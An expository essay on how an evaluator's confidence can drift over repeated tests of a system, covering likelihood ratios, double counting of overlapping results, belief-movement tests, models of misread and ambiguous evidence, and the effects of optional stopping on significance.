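# How researchers' confidence drifts through repeated testing of a system, and how recording practices limit the drift

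## What a series of tests can tell an evaluator

An evaluator is a person or team that tests a system and forms a view of it. The system can be anything that people test repeatedly, such as a measuring instrument, a spacecraft or an AI model. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests on a system, sees ten passes, and becomes much more confident that the system is sound. Passes are usually evidence that a system works, so the results may justify some of the added confidence, but perhaps not all of it. The evaluator may have read too much into an easy test, counted one result several times, or forgotten an awkward failure. The unjustified part is drift, and to measure it, someone must first work out how much the results should have changed the evaluator's confidence.

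### Likelihood ratios and odds

The evidential weight of a test result is how far it should move confidence in a hypothesis, such as that the system is sound. The likelihood ratio measures this weight. It is the probability of the result, say a pass, if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave confidence unchanged, however impressive the result looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence bears on the choice between two hypotheses only through this ratio.

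The ratio applies to odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 50% means odds of 1 and a confidence of 80% means odds of 4. The rule for updating them is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by the new odds plus one converts them back to a probability. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) gives a medical example. A doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having obstructive airway disease, or odds of 0.11, and then learns that the patient has smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than forty years. About 28% of patients with the disease have smoked that much, compared with 1.4% of patients without it, a ratio of about 20. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 2.27, which is a probability of 69%.

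An evaluator's conclusion after a test still depends on the probability they assigned before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a home Covid test that gives a positive result for 94% of infected people with symptoms and 2% of uninfected people with symptoms, a ratio of 47. A positive result raises a 5% probability of infection to 71%, and a 50% probability to 98%. Two evaluators who agree on the ratio can therefore disagree after the same result without either having misread it.

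When results are independent (a condition discussed below), their ratios multiply. Results with ratios of 2 and 3 together have a ratio of 6, whichever comes first. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good suggests checking a judgement by imagining that the same evidence had arrived in a different order. If the evaluator would then have reached a different conclusion, they have weighed something wrongly.

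### A system that is either sound or faulty

Suppose a system is either sound or faulty, and the evaluator starts out 50% confident that it is sound. The evaluator has a strong test and a weak one. Sound systems pass each test 95% of the time. Faulty systems pass the strong test 20% of the time and the weak test 90% of the time.

| Result | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Likelihood ratio for "sound" | Confidence after this one result |
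|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, strong test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Failure, strong test | 5% | 80% | 1/16 | 6% |
| Pass, weak test | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 | 51% |
| Failure, weak test | 5% | 10% | 1/2 | 33% |

A pass and a failure on the same test differ in weight. A pass on the strong test multiplies the odds on soundness by 4.75, while a failure divides them by 16. Deeks and Altman give a rule of thumb from medicine that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances. Of the four results in the table, only the strong test's failure meets it. The imbalance can also run the other way. In their smoking example, a heavy habit has a ratio of 20 in favour of disease, but the absence of one has a ratio of 0.73, which is only weak evidence against disease.

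The weak test is more misleading because its passes are common and nearly worthless as evidence. One failure halves the odds that the system is sound, and it takes about thirteen passes to restore them. If a system passes the weak test nine times and fails it once, the evaluator's confidence should fall from 50% to 45%, despite the 90% pass rate. A faulty system would be expected to pass at exactly that rate.

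If an evaluator sees ten weak passes and no failures, and the results are independent, the combined ratio is about 1.7 and the evaluator should end at about 63%. An evaluator who treats each pass as if it had a ratio of 1.5 reaches odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. After the first test, this evaluator is at 60% instead of 51%, an error small enough to escape notice, but it compounds with each further pass.

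Can people feel a difference as slight as a ratio of 1.06? Alan Turing, with whom Good worked on codebreaking during the Second World War, measured evidence on a logarithmic scale, so that weights add where ratios multiply. The unit was the deciban, which corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4, and Good calls it about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. A weak pass comes to roughly a quarter of a deciban. Turing had no experiment behind the figure, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out, only long experience of breaking ciphers. But if it is even roughly right, no feeling of the proper size goes with a weak pass, and an evaluator who feels reassured by one at all has probably been reassured too much. (Laboratory experiments have since measured how people weigh results of known strength.)

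An older sense of "weight" may add to the confusion. In the discussion printed with Good's paper, the philosopher T. Seidenfeld recalls that J. M. Keynes used the word for the total amount of evidence, favourable and unfavourable together. Weight in this sense grows with every test, whatever the result, so an evaluator could easily mistake a large number of reports for favourable evidence.

### When results overlap

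The figure of 63% depends on the ten passes being conditionally independent, which means that once the true state of the system is fixed, one result doesn't change the probability of the next. The multiplication rule requires this. Passes will still tend to occur together, because sound systems pass more often than faulty ones.

In *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, Salinas and Stanford (2024) illustrate conditional independence with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is at home 40% of the time, more often after six in the evening, and the dog barks mostly when she is out. The barking depends only on whether she is home, so once we know that, the hour doesn't help predict the barking. If it is after six and the dog is quiet, either clue alone would raise the probability that Carol is at home to 60%. Because the clues are conditionally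 independent, together they raise it to 77%.

Repeated runs of one test often fail this condition. Suppose the ten weak tests are near-copies, with almost the same input, equipment and scoring, so that a system that passes the first is nearly certain to pass the other nine. Then the other nine passes add almost no evidence, and the evaluator's confidence should stay at about 51%, the level it reached after the first pass. Treating such results as independent is double counting. So is counting one result twice because it appears in both a colleague's summary and the original report.

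Medical statisticians know this problem well because doctors often repeat tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a screening test that caught nine of ten bowel cancers. If a second run were independent of the first, given the patient's true state, the two runs together would catch 99%. The review describes a positive correlation between the runs as more plausible, and recommends repeating the calculation for low, moderate and high correlations when there are no data on it. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives some reasons to doubt independence: the second run may take place under the same conditions, at nearly the same time, with the same person reading the result. Balayla prefers using a different test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* is stricter, and describes independence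 as tenable only for tests that rest on different biology, such as inspecting diseased tissue and searching for genetic material.

An evaluator of machines or software usually doesn't know how much the tests overlap, so it is sensible to work out the answer under more than one assumption about the overlap. Both answers in the example are modest, and even under the generous assumption, ten weak passes provide less evidence than one strong pass.

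### Drift, learning and changes in the system

Drift is a change in confidence, over a series of tests, that the results do not justify. For the evaluator who went from 50% to 98% after ten independent weak passes, the results justified 13 points of the rise, and the other 35 are drift. If the ten tests were near-copies of one another, nearly all of the rise is drift. Confidence can also move in the wrong direction, as when an evaluator sees nine weak passes and one failure and becomes more confident.

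High confidence at the end of a series can come from ordinary learning as well as from drift. Three independent passes on the strong test justify 99% confidence, which is higher than the drifting evaluator ever reached. The two cases differ only in which tests the evaluator ran and how much evidence each result provided. An outsider who hears only the final figure cannot tell them apart, and after a year of testing the evaluator may not be able to either.

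The system itself may also have changed. A pump wears out, an engineer replaces a part, or a developer updates a model. The old results then describe an earlier state of the system, and the evaluator may reasonably adjust their confidence before anyone runs a new test. (Engineers use "drift" for a slow change in an instrument's readings, but an evaluator's confidence can drift even when the instrument hasn't changed.) A change in the system is easy to confuse with drift in the evaluator's confidence. A long run of passes followed by several failures might mean that a sound system has broken, or that it was always faulty and the evaluator overrated the early passes. Dates and version numbers help to distinguish these cases.

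Another kind of change in confidence can look like drift and still be justified. All the figures above assume that the system is either sound or faulty in the way described, but the truth may be something that nobody has listed. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995). An inspector has a box of parts from one of eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. A defective part doubles the odds that the box came from the bad machine, and a good part multiplies them by about 4/5. If five of the first twelve parts are defective, the probability of the bad machine rises from 9% to about 40%, which seems reasonable. If the inspector drew fifty parts and all were defective, the same arithmetic would make it almost certain that the box came from the bad machine, but no sensible inspector would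 believe that a machine with one defect in three had produced it.

Jaynes's remedy is to add a third hypothesis, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the parts are defective. He gives it a starting probability of one in a million, but eleven defective parts in a row make it more likely than not. An inspector who then abandons both original hypotheses has not drifted, even though nothing in the original calculation pointed to that change. For an evaluator who has seen a long run of passes, the missing hypothesis might be that the test equipment reports a pass whatever happens.

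### Planned tests and things noticed along the way

The same observation can also have very different weight depending on whether it came from confirmatory or exploratory work, though both are useful. In a confirmatory test, the evaluator fixes the hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing the results. In exploratory work, the evaluator looks around without such a plan, notices something odd, and wonders what it means.

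Suppose a fault would show up in only one of twenty checks. That check behaves like the strong test, so a faulty system fails it 80% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. Each of the other nineteen checks fails 5% of the time whether the system is sound or faulty. If the evaluator knows beforehand which check is sensitive to the fault, a failure on it has a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of a fault. If the evaluator doesn't know, runs all twenty, and finds a single failure, the ratio is exactly 1. A sound system also produces one failure in twenty checks on average, so the single failure is no evidence of a fault, although it may look just like the one with a ratio of 16 to 1.

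The evaluator can use the odd result to decide where to look next. If they name the failed check in advance and rerun it independently of the first run, a second failure favours a fault by a ratio of 13 to 1. The odd result is therefore worth recording, as long as nobody treats it as confirmation.

Three kinds of record help an evaluator avoid confusing these things. An exploratory note records something the evaluator noticed without a plan fixed in advance, and is useful for forming hypotheses. A preregistration is a time-stamped record of hypotheses, methods and analysis that the evaluator makes before seeing the results. A run log records every test run, including the failed, abandoned and ambiguous ones. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* treats using all the evidence one has, rather than a chosen part of it, as the essence of objectivity. In the sound-or-faulty example, nine weak passes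 and one failure justify 45% confidence that the system is sound. If the failure drops out of the record, perhaps because somebody blamed it on a loose cable, the remaining nine passes appear to justify 62%.

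## How confidence should move, and formal models of how it goes astray

When a failure is missing from the record, an outsider can prove the mistake only by finding that result, and often nobody can find it. A check based only on how the evaluator's confidence changed would therefore be useful. Probability theory provides part of such a check, and it also allows exact models of how an honest evaluator goes wrong.

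### What to expect before a test

Take the weak test again, with its pass rates of 95% for sound systems and 90% for faulty ones. An evaluator who is 50% confident that a system is sound should expect a pass with probability 92.5%, halfway between the two rates. A pass would raise their confidence to 51.35%, and a failure would cut it to 33.33%. If we weight each figure by its probability, the average is the confidence they started with:

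0.925 × 51.35% + 0.075 × 33.33% = 50%

This would happen with any test. Write H for "the system is sound" and E for "it passes". A sound system either passes or doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

P(H given E) is the confidence the evaluator should have after a pass, and P(H given not E) is the confidence they should have after a failure. The right-hand side of the second line is therefore their expected confidence after the test, and it equals their present confidence. The same is true of a long series of tests, because the expected change from each test is zero.

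The rule takes its name from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A short entry of the same title on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, lists two older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Mathematicians call a series of numbers that follows this rule a martingale.

The rule allows an evaluator to expect that their confidence will probably rise. Before the weak test, a rise is 92.5% likely but would be little more than one point, while the unlikely fall would be nearly 17 points. Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that when someone is very sure of a theory, a successful prediction can add almost nothing to their confidence, and a failed one must reduce it a great deal.

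The rule forbids counting every possible outcome in favour of the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. An accused woman's fear in prison was taken as proof of her guilt, but so was calm, since witches were believed to pretend innocence. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, which for Yudkowsky is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. An evaluator can make the same mistake by taking passes as a sign that the system works and failures as a sign that the testing is thorough.

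The rule also exposes smaller errors. The evaluator who gave every weak pass a ratio of 1.5 would go from 50% to 60% after a first pass and, if they read failures correctly, to 33% after a failure. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 58%. The evaluator could therefore predict before running the test that it will make them eight points more confident on average, so they should either raise their confidence now or conclude that they will misread the result.

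Drift is harder for an outsider to detect, because the average in the rule uses the evaluator's own probabilities. A colleague who knows that the system is sound should expect the evaluator's confidence to rise, from 50% to about 79% on average after one strong test. Therefore, a rise in confidence, or even a series of rises, does not prove drift.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a statistical test that uses only the probabilities a person stated over time. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief, so a change from 50% to 60% adds 0.1², or 0.01. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when the person is certain either way. If someone updates correctly, their expected movement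 over any period equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the belief now and r the belief after the next result. Then

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the result arrives, and p − r is zero on average by conservation of expected evidence. So the left side is also zero on average, at this step and every later one.

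Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and states a probability that both will be heads.

| Coins | Belief that both are heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾, also 3/16, and none remains at the end.

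Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 probability forecasts that other researchers had collected between 2011 and 2014 from 3,408 people on 291 world events. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty warranted. Random reporting errors could explain this excess only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster near 50%. The excess also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended strongly to repeat this in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and the predictions of a website's baseball algorithm moved about 7% too little.

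Excess movement means that beliefs tend to swing back towards 50%. The forecasters changed their beliefs too much, and the test is much better suited to detecting that fault than a gradual drift towards one conclusion.

The difficulty is worst with a single series of beliefs. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a correct updater will exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. Eleven swings of 50 points each would exceed that limit. There is no corresponding lower limit, so nobody can reject a single series of very small steps as irrational, wherever it leads. For example, suppose a machine has a 50% chance of surviving a hundred-day trial and the same small risk of breaking down each day. Each day without a breakdown should make an observer slightly more confident. If the machine survives, the observer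 will have moved correctly from 50% to certainty in a hundred small steps, with a total movement of about 0.003.

For this reason, the evaluator who overrated ten weak passes and climbed from 50% to 98% is hard to catch. Their movement is about 0.03, against an uncertainty reduction of 0.23, so if anything they appear to have changed their mind too little. If the system later proves faulty, the fall from 98% to zero brings the movement to about 1.0, four times the expected amount but still well inside the limit. The test also misses any error in an update that starts at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

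Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests should be better than the movement test at detecting drift towards one particular conclusion. The simplest is to average the signed changes in belief over many series and check whether the result differs from zero. In one of their simulations, people updated correctly but started at 60% when 50% was right. With a hundred series, the simple average detected the problem 52% of the time and the movement test 6% of the time, hardly more than its rate of false alarms. An evaluator who has assessed a hundred systems could average their own changes in the same way. But a nonzero average can come from a bad starting point, as in the simulation, as well as from misread results, and the method doesn't work for someone who has only one system to look at.

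### Could a predictable shift be rational?

People can often tell which way their opinions will move, for instance when they choose a university or pick up a partisan book. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that such predictable changes of confidence, which we have so far treated as mistakes, can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence is ambiguous in this sense when a rational person should be unsure how confident it ought to make them.

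In Dorst's main example, a word puzzle, an invented character named Haley wonders whether a fair coin landed heads. She will see a string of letters and blanks. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make an English word, such as P_A_ET (planet). If it landed tails, no word fits. She has seven seconds, and if there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it. If she finds one, she knows that the coin landed heads, but if she doesn't, she may suspect that she is missing something obvious.

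On the standard view, Haley learns only that her search failed in that case, so her confidence in heads should drop to 33%. Dorst thinks she may also be responding to subtle hints in the string. If there is a word she missed, the string looks like a word, and her confidence should rise to 67%. If there is no word, it should fall to 33%. The ambiguity is that Haley cannot be sure which of these situations she is in.

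| What happens | Probability | Confidence in heads, standard view | Confidence in heads, Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| A word exists and Haley misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| A word exists and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst's column is always at least as close to the truth as the standard one, and sometimes closer, so Haley should prefer it. Yet she can predict, before seeing the string, that her rational confidence will rise by eight points on average.

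*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, replies that the ambiguity disappears once someone specifies what Haley observes. If a string counts as looking like a word exactly when there is one, she can't use that property, because she can't observe it. She can observe her own impression that the string looks like a word. She can estimate beforehand how often she would have that impression when there is a word and when there isn't, and then update as usual. Suppose she would have it for two thirds of the words she misses and for one third of the strings with no word. Her confidence that there is a word should then be 100% if she finds one, 50% if she finds none but has the impression, and 20% if she finds none and lacks the impression. Her expected confidence is again 50%, so the predictable shift disappears.

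A commenter on the post proposes a bet based on a smaller predicted shift, from 50% to 52%. The commenter would pay 50 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the coin landed heads, and 48 cents for the right to receive, after the search, a contract worth a dollar if it landed tails. Together they cost 98 cents and always pay a dollar. The bet is less damaging than it looks, because in Dorst's model Haley would sell the tails contract for 48 cents after the search only if her confidence in heads had risen, which happens only when the coin landed heads and the contract is worthless. If the commenter wants to buy it before the search, Haley can reply that it is worth 50 cents to her now.

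The disagreement is over whether rational people always know what they have observed. Dorst thinks someone can respond to a hint without being able to tell for certain that it was there. The LessWrong post accepts that real people, who can't hold a consistent set of beliefs about all possible evidence, may well shift as Dorst describes, but it treats the shift as a sign of imperfect reasoning.

Dorst also ran a preregistered experiment. Some participants saw strings that could be completed if a coin had landed heads, and others saw strings that could be completed if it had landed tails. After four coins and four strings, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in one group and 36.3% in the other. Two other groups drew marbles from urns, which gave evidence that could be weak but was clear in meaning, and their confidence diverged significantly less. The experiment supports Dorst's account of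 how people behave, but it can't show that they were right to behave that way, and on the LessWrong post's account, ordinary errors would produce much the same result.

A large, lasting shift needs a further assumption. Suppose Haley searches many strings for many coins and starts out 50% confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. If she could predict that she would end up 90% confident, she would have to regard that later confidence as exaggerated, and she shouldn't want her later self making decisions for her. Dorst's main solution is to assume that she forgets each string after searching it and keeps only her resulting confidence, and to require only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the questions she cares about. Each search then seems worth doing when she comes to it, even though she would have rejected the whole series at the outset. Dorst considers each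 step rational but calls the result a kind of tragedy.

An evaluator who reads through a program looking for a bug is in Haley's position. If they find one, the question is settled, but if they don't, they may wonder whether they looked hard enough. On Dorst's view, their confidence that there is a bug could reasonably creep upwards. A test with a clear pass mark and known pass rates doesn't have this ambiguity. Dorst proves that without ambiguity, any update a rational person should welcome obeys the conservation rule. So in such a test, an evaluator who can predict their own rise in confidence has made a mistake by Dorst's standards as well as by the usual ones.

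### Misreading contrary results

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models an evaluator who makes one kind of mistake. There are two hypotheses, equally likely at the start, and each result points to the true one with probability θ. Once the evaluator leans towards one hypothesis, they misread a result against it as supporting it with probability q. They read supporting results correctly, calculate correctly, and don't know that they misread anything.

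Suppose this evaluator has come to believe the wrong hypothesis. A result will seem to support it either because it really does, which happens with probability 1 − θ, or because it points the other way and the evaluator misreads it, which happens with probability qθ. If these add up to more than one half, the false belief will tend to grow with further testing:

(1 − θ) + qθ > ½, which is the same as q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

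An evaluator below this threshold eventually finds the truth, but one above it may become certain of the wrong hypothesis and stay certain, however many results come in. The table gives the probability of this for someone who misreads half of all contrary results.

| Probability that a result points to the truth (θ) | Likelihood ratio of a result | Misreading rate above which error can last | Chance of lasting error if q is one half |
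|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 44% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 17% | 34% |

Weak tests carry the most risk, because the threshold approaches zero as θ approaches one half, and even a slight tendency to misread results then exceeds it. Starting out in favor of the wrong hypothesis adds to the risk. In another of Rabin and Schrag's examples, θ is 0.551 and the evaluator begins 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis. If they misread a third of contrary results, there is nearly an 80% chance that they will never abandon it. Extra tests strengthen the bias here, although people often assume that enough testing will correct it.

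Rabin and Schrag also use the model to show that such an evaluator's stated confidence is too high on average, because the evaluator has probably held their present view for most of the testing and misread some results as supporting it. For some orders of results, however, it is too low. Suppose θ = 0.75, q = ½, and the evaluator believes they have seen three results for soundness and two against. They will be 75% confident that the system is sound, whatever the order. But if the three favourable results came first, an observer who knew about the bias and the order should be only 40% confident, since the second and third may have been misread, while the two contrary results must have been read correctly. If the two contrary results came first, the observer should be 87% confident, because the evaluator came to believe the system was sound despite a bias against that view. Someone who has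 recently changed their mind may therefore be less confident than the evidence warrants.

In extreme cases, an evaluator can be confident in the hypothesis that is less likely to be true. If θ is 0.75 and the evaluator misreads 95% of contrary results, an apparent score of five to two makes them 96% confident when they should be only 38% confident. Such a mixed score is very rare with a bias that strong, because almost every result seems to agree with the first. The problem is far more common at moderate settings. If θ is 0.6 and the evaluator misreads half of contrary results (q = ½), there is about a 27% chance that after fifty results they favour the hypothesis that is less likely to be true.

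Rabin and Schrag admit that their model is crude. It keeps q the same however strongly the evaluator believes, though a firm believer would presumably misread more. It also does not explain why people misread results, but Rabin and Schrag describe one way this can happen with an example from teaching. A pupil gives an unclear answer in an exam, and the teacher, who thinks highly of the pupil, gives it the benefit of the doubt. That is reasonable, but the teacher later makes the mistake of treating the good mark as fresh evidence of the pupil's ability.

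### Storing the interpretation instead of the result

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model that mistake in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, some results clearly favour one hypothesis, some clearly favour the other, and some are ambiguous, meaning they could be read either way. Ambiguous results are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the evaluator's confidence. But the evaluator interprets each one according to their current belief, remembers only the interpretation, and later counts it as a clear result.

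Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that a system is sound and sees one favourable result with a likelihood ratio of 2, followed by four ambiguous ones. The evidence justifies 67% confidence. But after the first result the evaluator leans towards soundness, so they record the next four as favourable too, each with a ratio of 2. Five such results give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. The evaluator has invented no data and made no arithmetic error. Anyone who checked their notes would find five favourable results and agree with the 97% figure.

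Fryer and colleagues show how the same process can move two people's beliefs further apart. Both people see the same eight observations, of which three clearly support hypothesis A, one clearly supports B, three are ambiguous, and one carries no information. Each clear result is twice as likely under the hypothesis it supports as under the other. One person starts 75% confident in A and the other 25%. If they ignored the ambiguous results, they would finish at 92% and 57%, each more confident in A than before. Instead, the first reads the ambiguous results as support for A and reaches 99%, while the second reads them as support for B and drops to 14%.

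Error can last in this model when the share of ambiguous results exceeds (p − ½)/p, where p is the probability that a clear result points to the truth. This is Rabin and Schrag's threshold with the share of ambiguous results in place of the misreading rate. If clear results have a ratio of 2, error can last when more than a quarter of all results are ambiguous.

Interpreting an ambiguous result in light of current belief can be sensible when someone has to act at once. An engineer who sees an odd reading from a pump must decide whether to shut it down, and should use what they already know about the pump to decide. Fryer and colleagues prove that this approach is close to the best available for a person who cares mainly about the next few decisions. The harm comes from reusing the interpretation as evidence. Fryer and colleagues also find that a person who decided each ambiguous case by tossing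 a coin would eventually learn the truth, but would make many bad decisions along the way.

An evaluator with a notebook has an easier remedy, which is to record ambiguous results as "ambiguous". In the example, the record would then show one favourable result and four ambiguous ones, and anyone who later worked out the answer from it would get 67%. The engineer can still shut down the pump, as long as the record lists that decision separately from the reading that prompted it.

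The label is also useful if ambiguous results turn out to be evidence about the system. Suppose that 20% of results are ambiguous when a system is sound and 30% when it is faulty. Each ambiguous result has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and counts against soundness. One favourable result and four ambiguous ones now justify only 28% confidence that the system is sound. An evaluator who wrote "ambiguous" can make this correction after learning the rates. If they had written "favourable" five times, they could not tell which results to correct, and their confidence would stay at 97%.

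Fryer and colleagues ran an online experiment to test whether people behave like this. They recruited 608 participants through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The topics were whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity causes rising temperatures. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −8 to +8, then read six short summaries of real research. Earlier readers had rated two of the summaries as clearly for the proposition, two as clearly against, and two as in between. After each summary, participants rated which way its evidence pointed, without being able to reread it. At the end, they gave their opinion again.

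Participants' prior opinions affected their ratings. Those at opposite ends of the opinion scale differed by about two points on the summaries that supported human-caused warming, and by a little under one point on the unclear death penalty summary. These effects are modest and don't by themselves show an error, since a person who updates correctly may also use what they already know to interpret unclear evidence. The effect was no larger for unclear summaries than for clear ones, although Fryer and colleagues warn that a one-point difference near the middle of the scale may not mean the same as one near the end.

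The change in opinion is a better guide to whether people counted their own readings of the summaries as evidence. The summaries on each topic were close to neutral overall, so a person who weighed them evenly should have moved towards the middle or not moved at all. But 23% of participants became more extreme on climate change, 31% on the death penalty, and 46% on at least one of the two. The last figure rises to 55% if extremeness is measured from the average final opinion instead of from zero. The overall spread of opinion grew significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty.

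Some of these moves may be noise. Everyone in the experiment read the summaries, so nobody knows how many people would have drifted outwards on a 17-point scale just from answering the same question twice. Fryer and colleagues also accept that no experiment of this kind can rule out correct updating, because a participant may have background beliefs that make an extreme response reasonable. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) provides some support from another setting, a study of how clients form opinions of financial advisers. Agnew and colleagues report that almost two thirds of the participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to reinforce what they already believe.

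One of Fryer and colleagues' results fits neither their own model nor Rabin and Schrag's. When they separated participants by opinion, people skewed their readings of the summaries they agreed with and read the opposing ones fairly accurately. In both models, at least some of the error comes from misreading ambiguous or contrary results. Fryer and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants in each group to be sure of the pattern. If the pattern holds, evaluators who double-check only surprising failures are checking the wrong results and should recheck the passes that seemed to confirm what they thought.

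## Repeated looks at the data and long runs without failure

An evaluator who reads every result correctly can still go wrong in choosing when to stop testing. Statisticians call it optional stopping when someone decides whether to continue by looking at the results so far. This undermines the significance test, the most common way of judging results in science, even though it seems sensible to stop once the answer is clear.

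### Stopping at a significant result

Suppose a developer updates a system and an evaluator wants to know whether its average score has changed. The evaluator calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the update had no effect (the null hypothesis). By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. If the update had no effect, an evaluator who collects a fixed number of scores and tests them once has a 5% chance of a false positive.

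Now suppose the evaluator tests after the first twenty scores and stops if the result is significant. Otherwise they collect twenty more, test all forty together, and so on. The average difference varies by chance, and testing ends the first time it crosses the significance threshold. More scores might have brought it back below the threshold, but the evaluator never collects them. Each look therefore adds to the chance of a false positive.

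Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of this effect in 1969. Stuart Pocock gives the figures, rounded, in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten tests on ten separate sets of data would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Ten looks at one growing set give only a 19% chance, because each look includes all the earlier data. These figures apply to measurements on a continuous scale. When each comparison has only two possible outcomes, the chance rises more slowly, to 5.5% after ten looks and 23% after a hundred, according to *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Five or fewer such comparisons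 can't produce a significant result, even if they all go in the same direction.

A stricter threshold can restore the 5% rate. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's threshold for ten looks as 1.07% at each look. The correction works only if the evaluator fixes the number and timing of the looks in advance.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

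Suppose a system passes nine of twelve runs, and an evaluator tests the null hypothesis that it passes only half the time. If the evaluator planned twelve runs, the p-value is 7.3%. If they planned to stop at the third failure, which came on the twelfth run, it is 3.3%. The system did the same thing in both cases, but the result is significant at the 5% level only under the second plan, because the plan determines which other results could have occurred.

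Under both plans, the likelihood ratio from the twelve results is 4.8 to 1 in favour of a pass rate of 75% over one of 50%. Given the results, whether the evaluator stops depends on the plan and not on the true pass rate. The plan therefore contributes the same factor to the probability under each hypothesis, and the factor cancels in the ratio. Many Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it by this ratio, conclude that the stopping rule is irrelevant.

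Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, checked this by simulating 20,000 small experiments with no effect and 20,000 with a moderate one. Among the experiments whose data favoured "no effect" by about 3.5 to 1, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had an effect. That ratio, 3.6 to 1, was close to the calculated odds. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample reached 25, and the calculated odds still matched the true proportions.

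Error statisticians judge evidence by how often the method that produced it would mislead. One of them, the philosopher Deborah Mayo, argues in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* that a claim is not warranted if the method made it easy to find support for it even if it was false. The last row of the table supports this view. Mayo quotes the Bayesians Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who accepted in 1963 that an experimenter who never gives up is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, but held that the data should count exactly as if the sample size had been fixed. Mayo accepts some searches that continue until they succeed. For example, police who search a whole DNA database for a match are using a reliable procedure to find a specific source, and searching further doesn't make a false match easy.

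Part of the conflict comes from treating "significant" as a measure of evidential weight. In an example of Rouder's, 527 of 1,000 coins land tails. The result is significant at the 5% level, but it favours a 52.5% chance of tails over an even chance by only 4.3 to 1. It is also much harder to reach a high likelihood ratio by continuing to test than to reach a significant p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the ratio against it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the evaluator continues.

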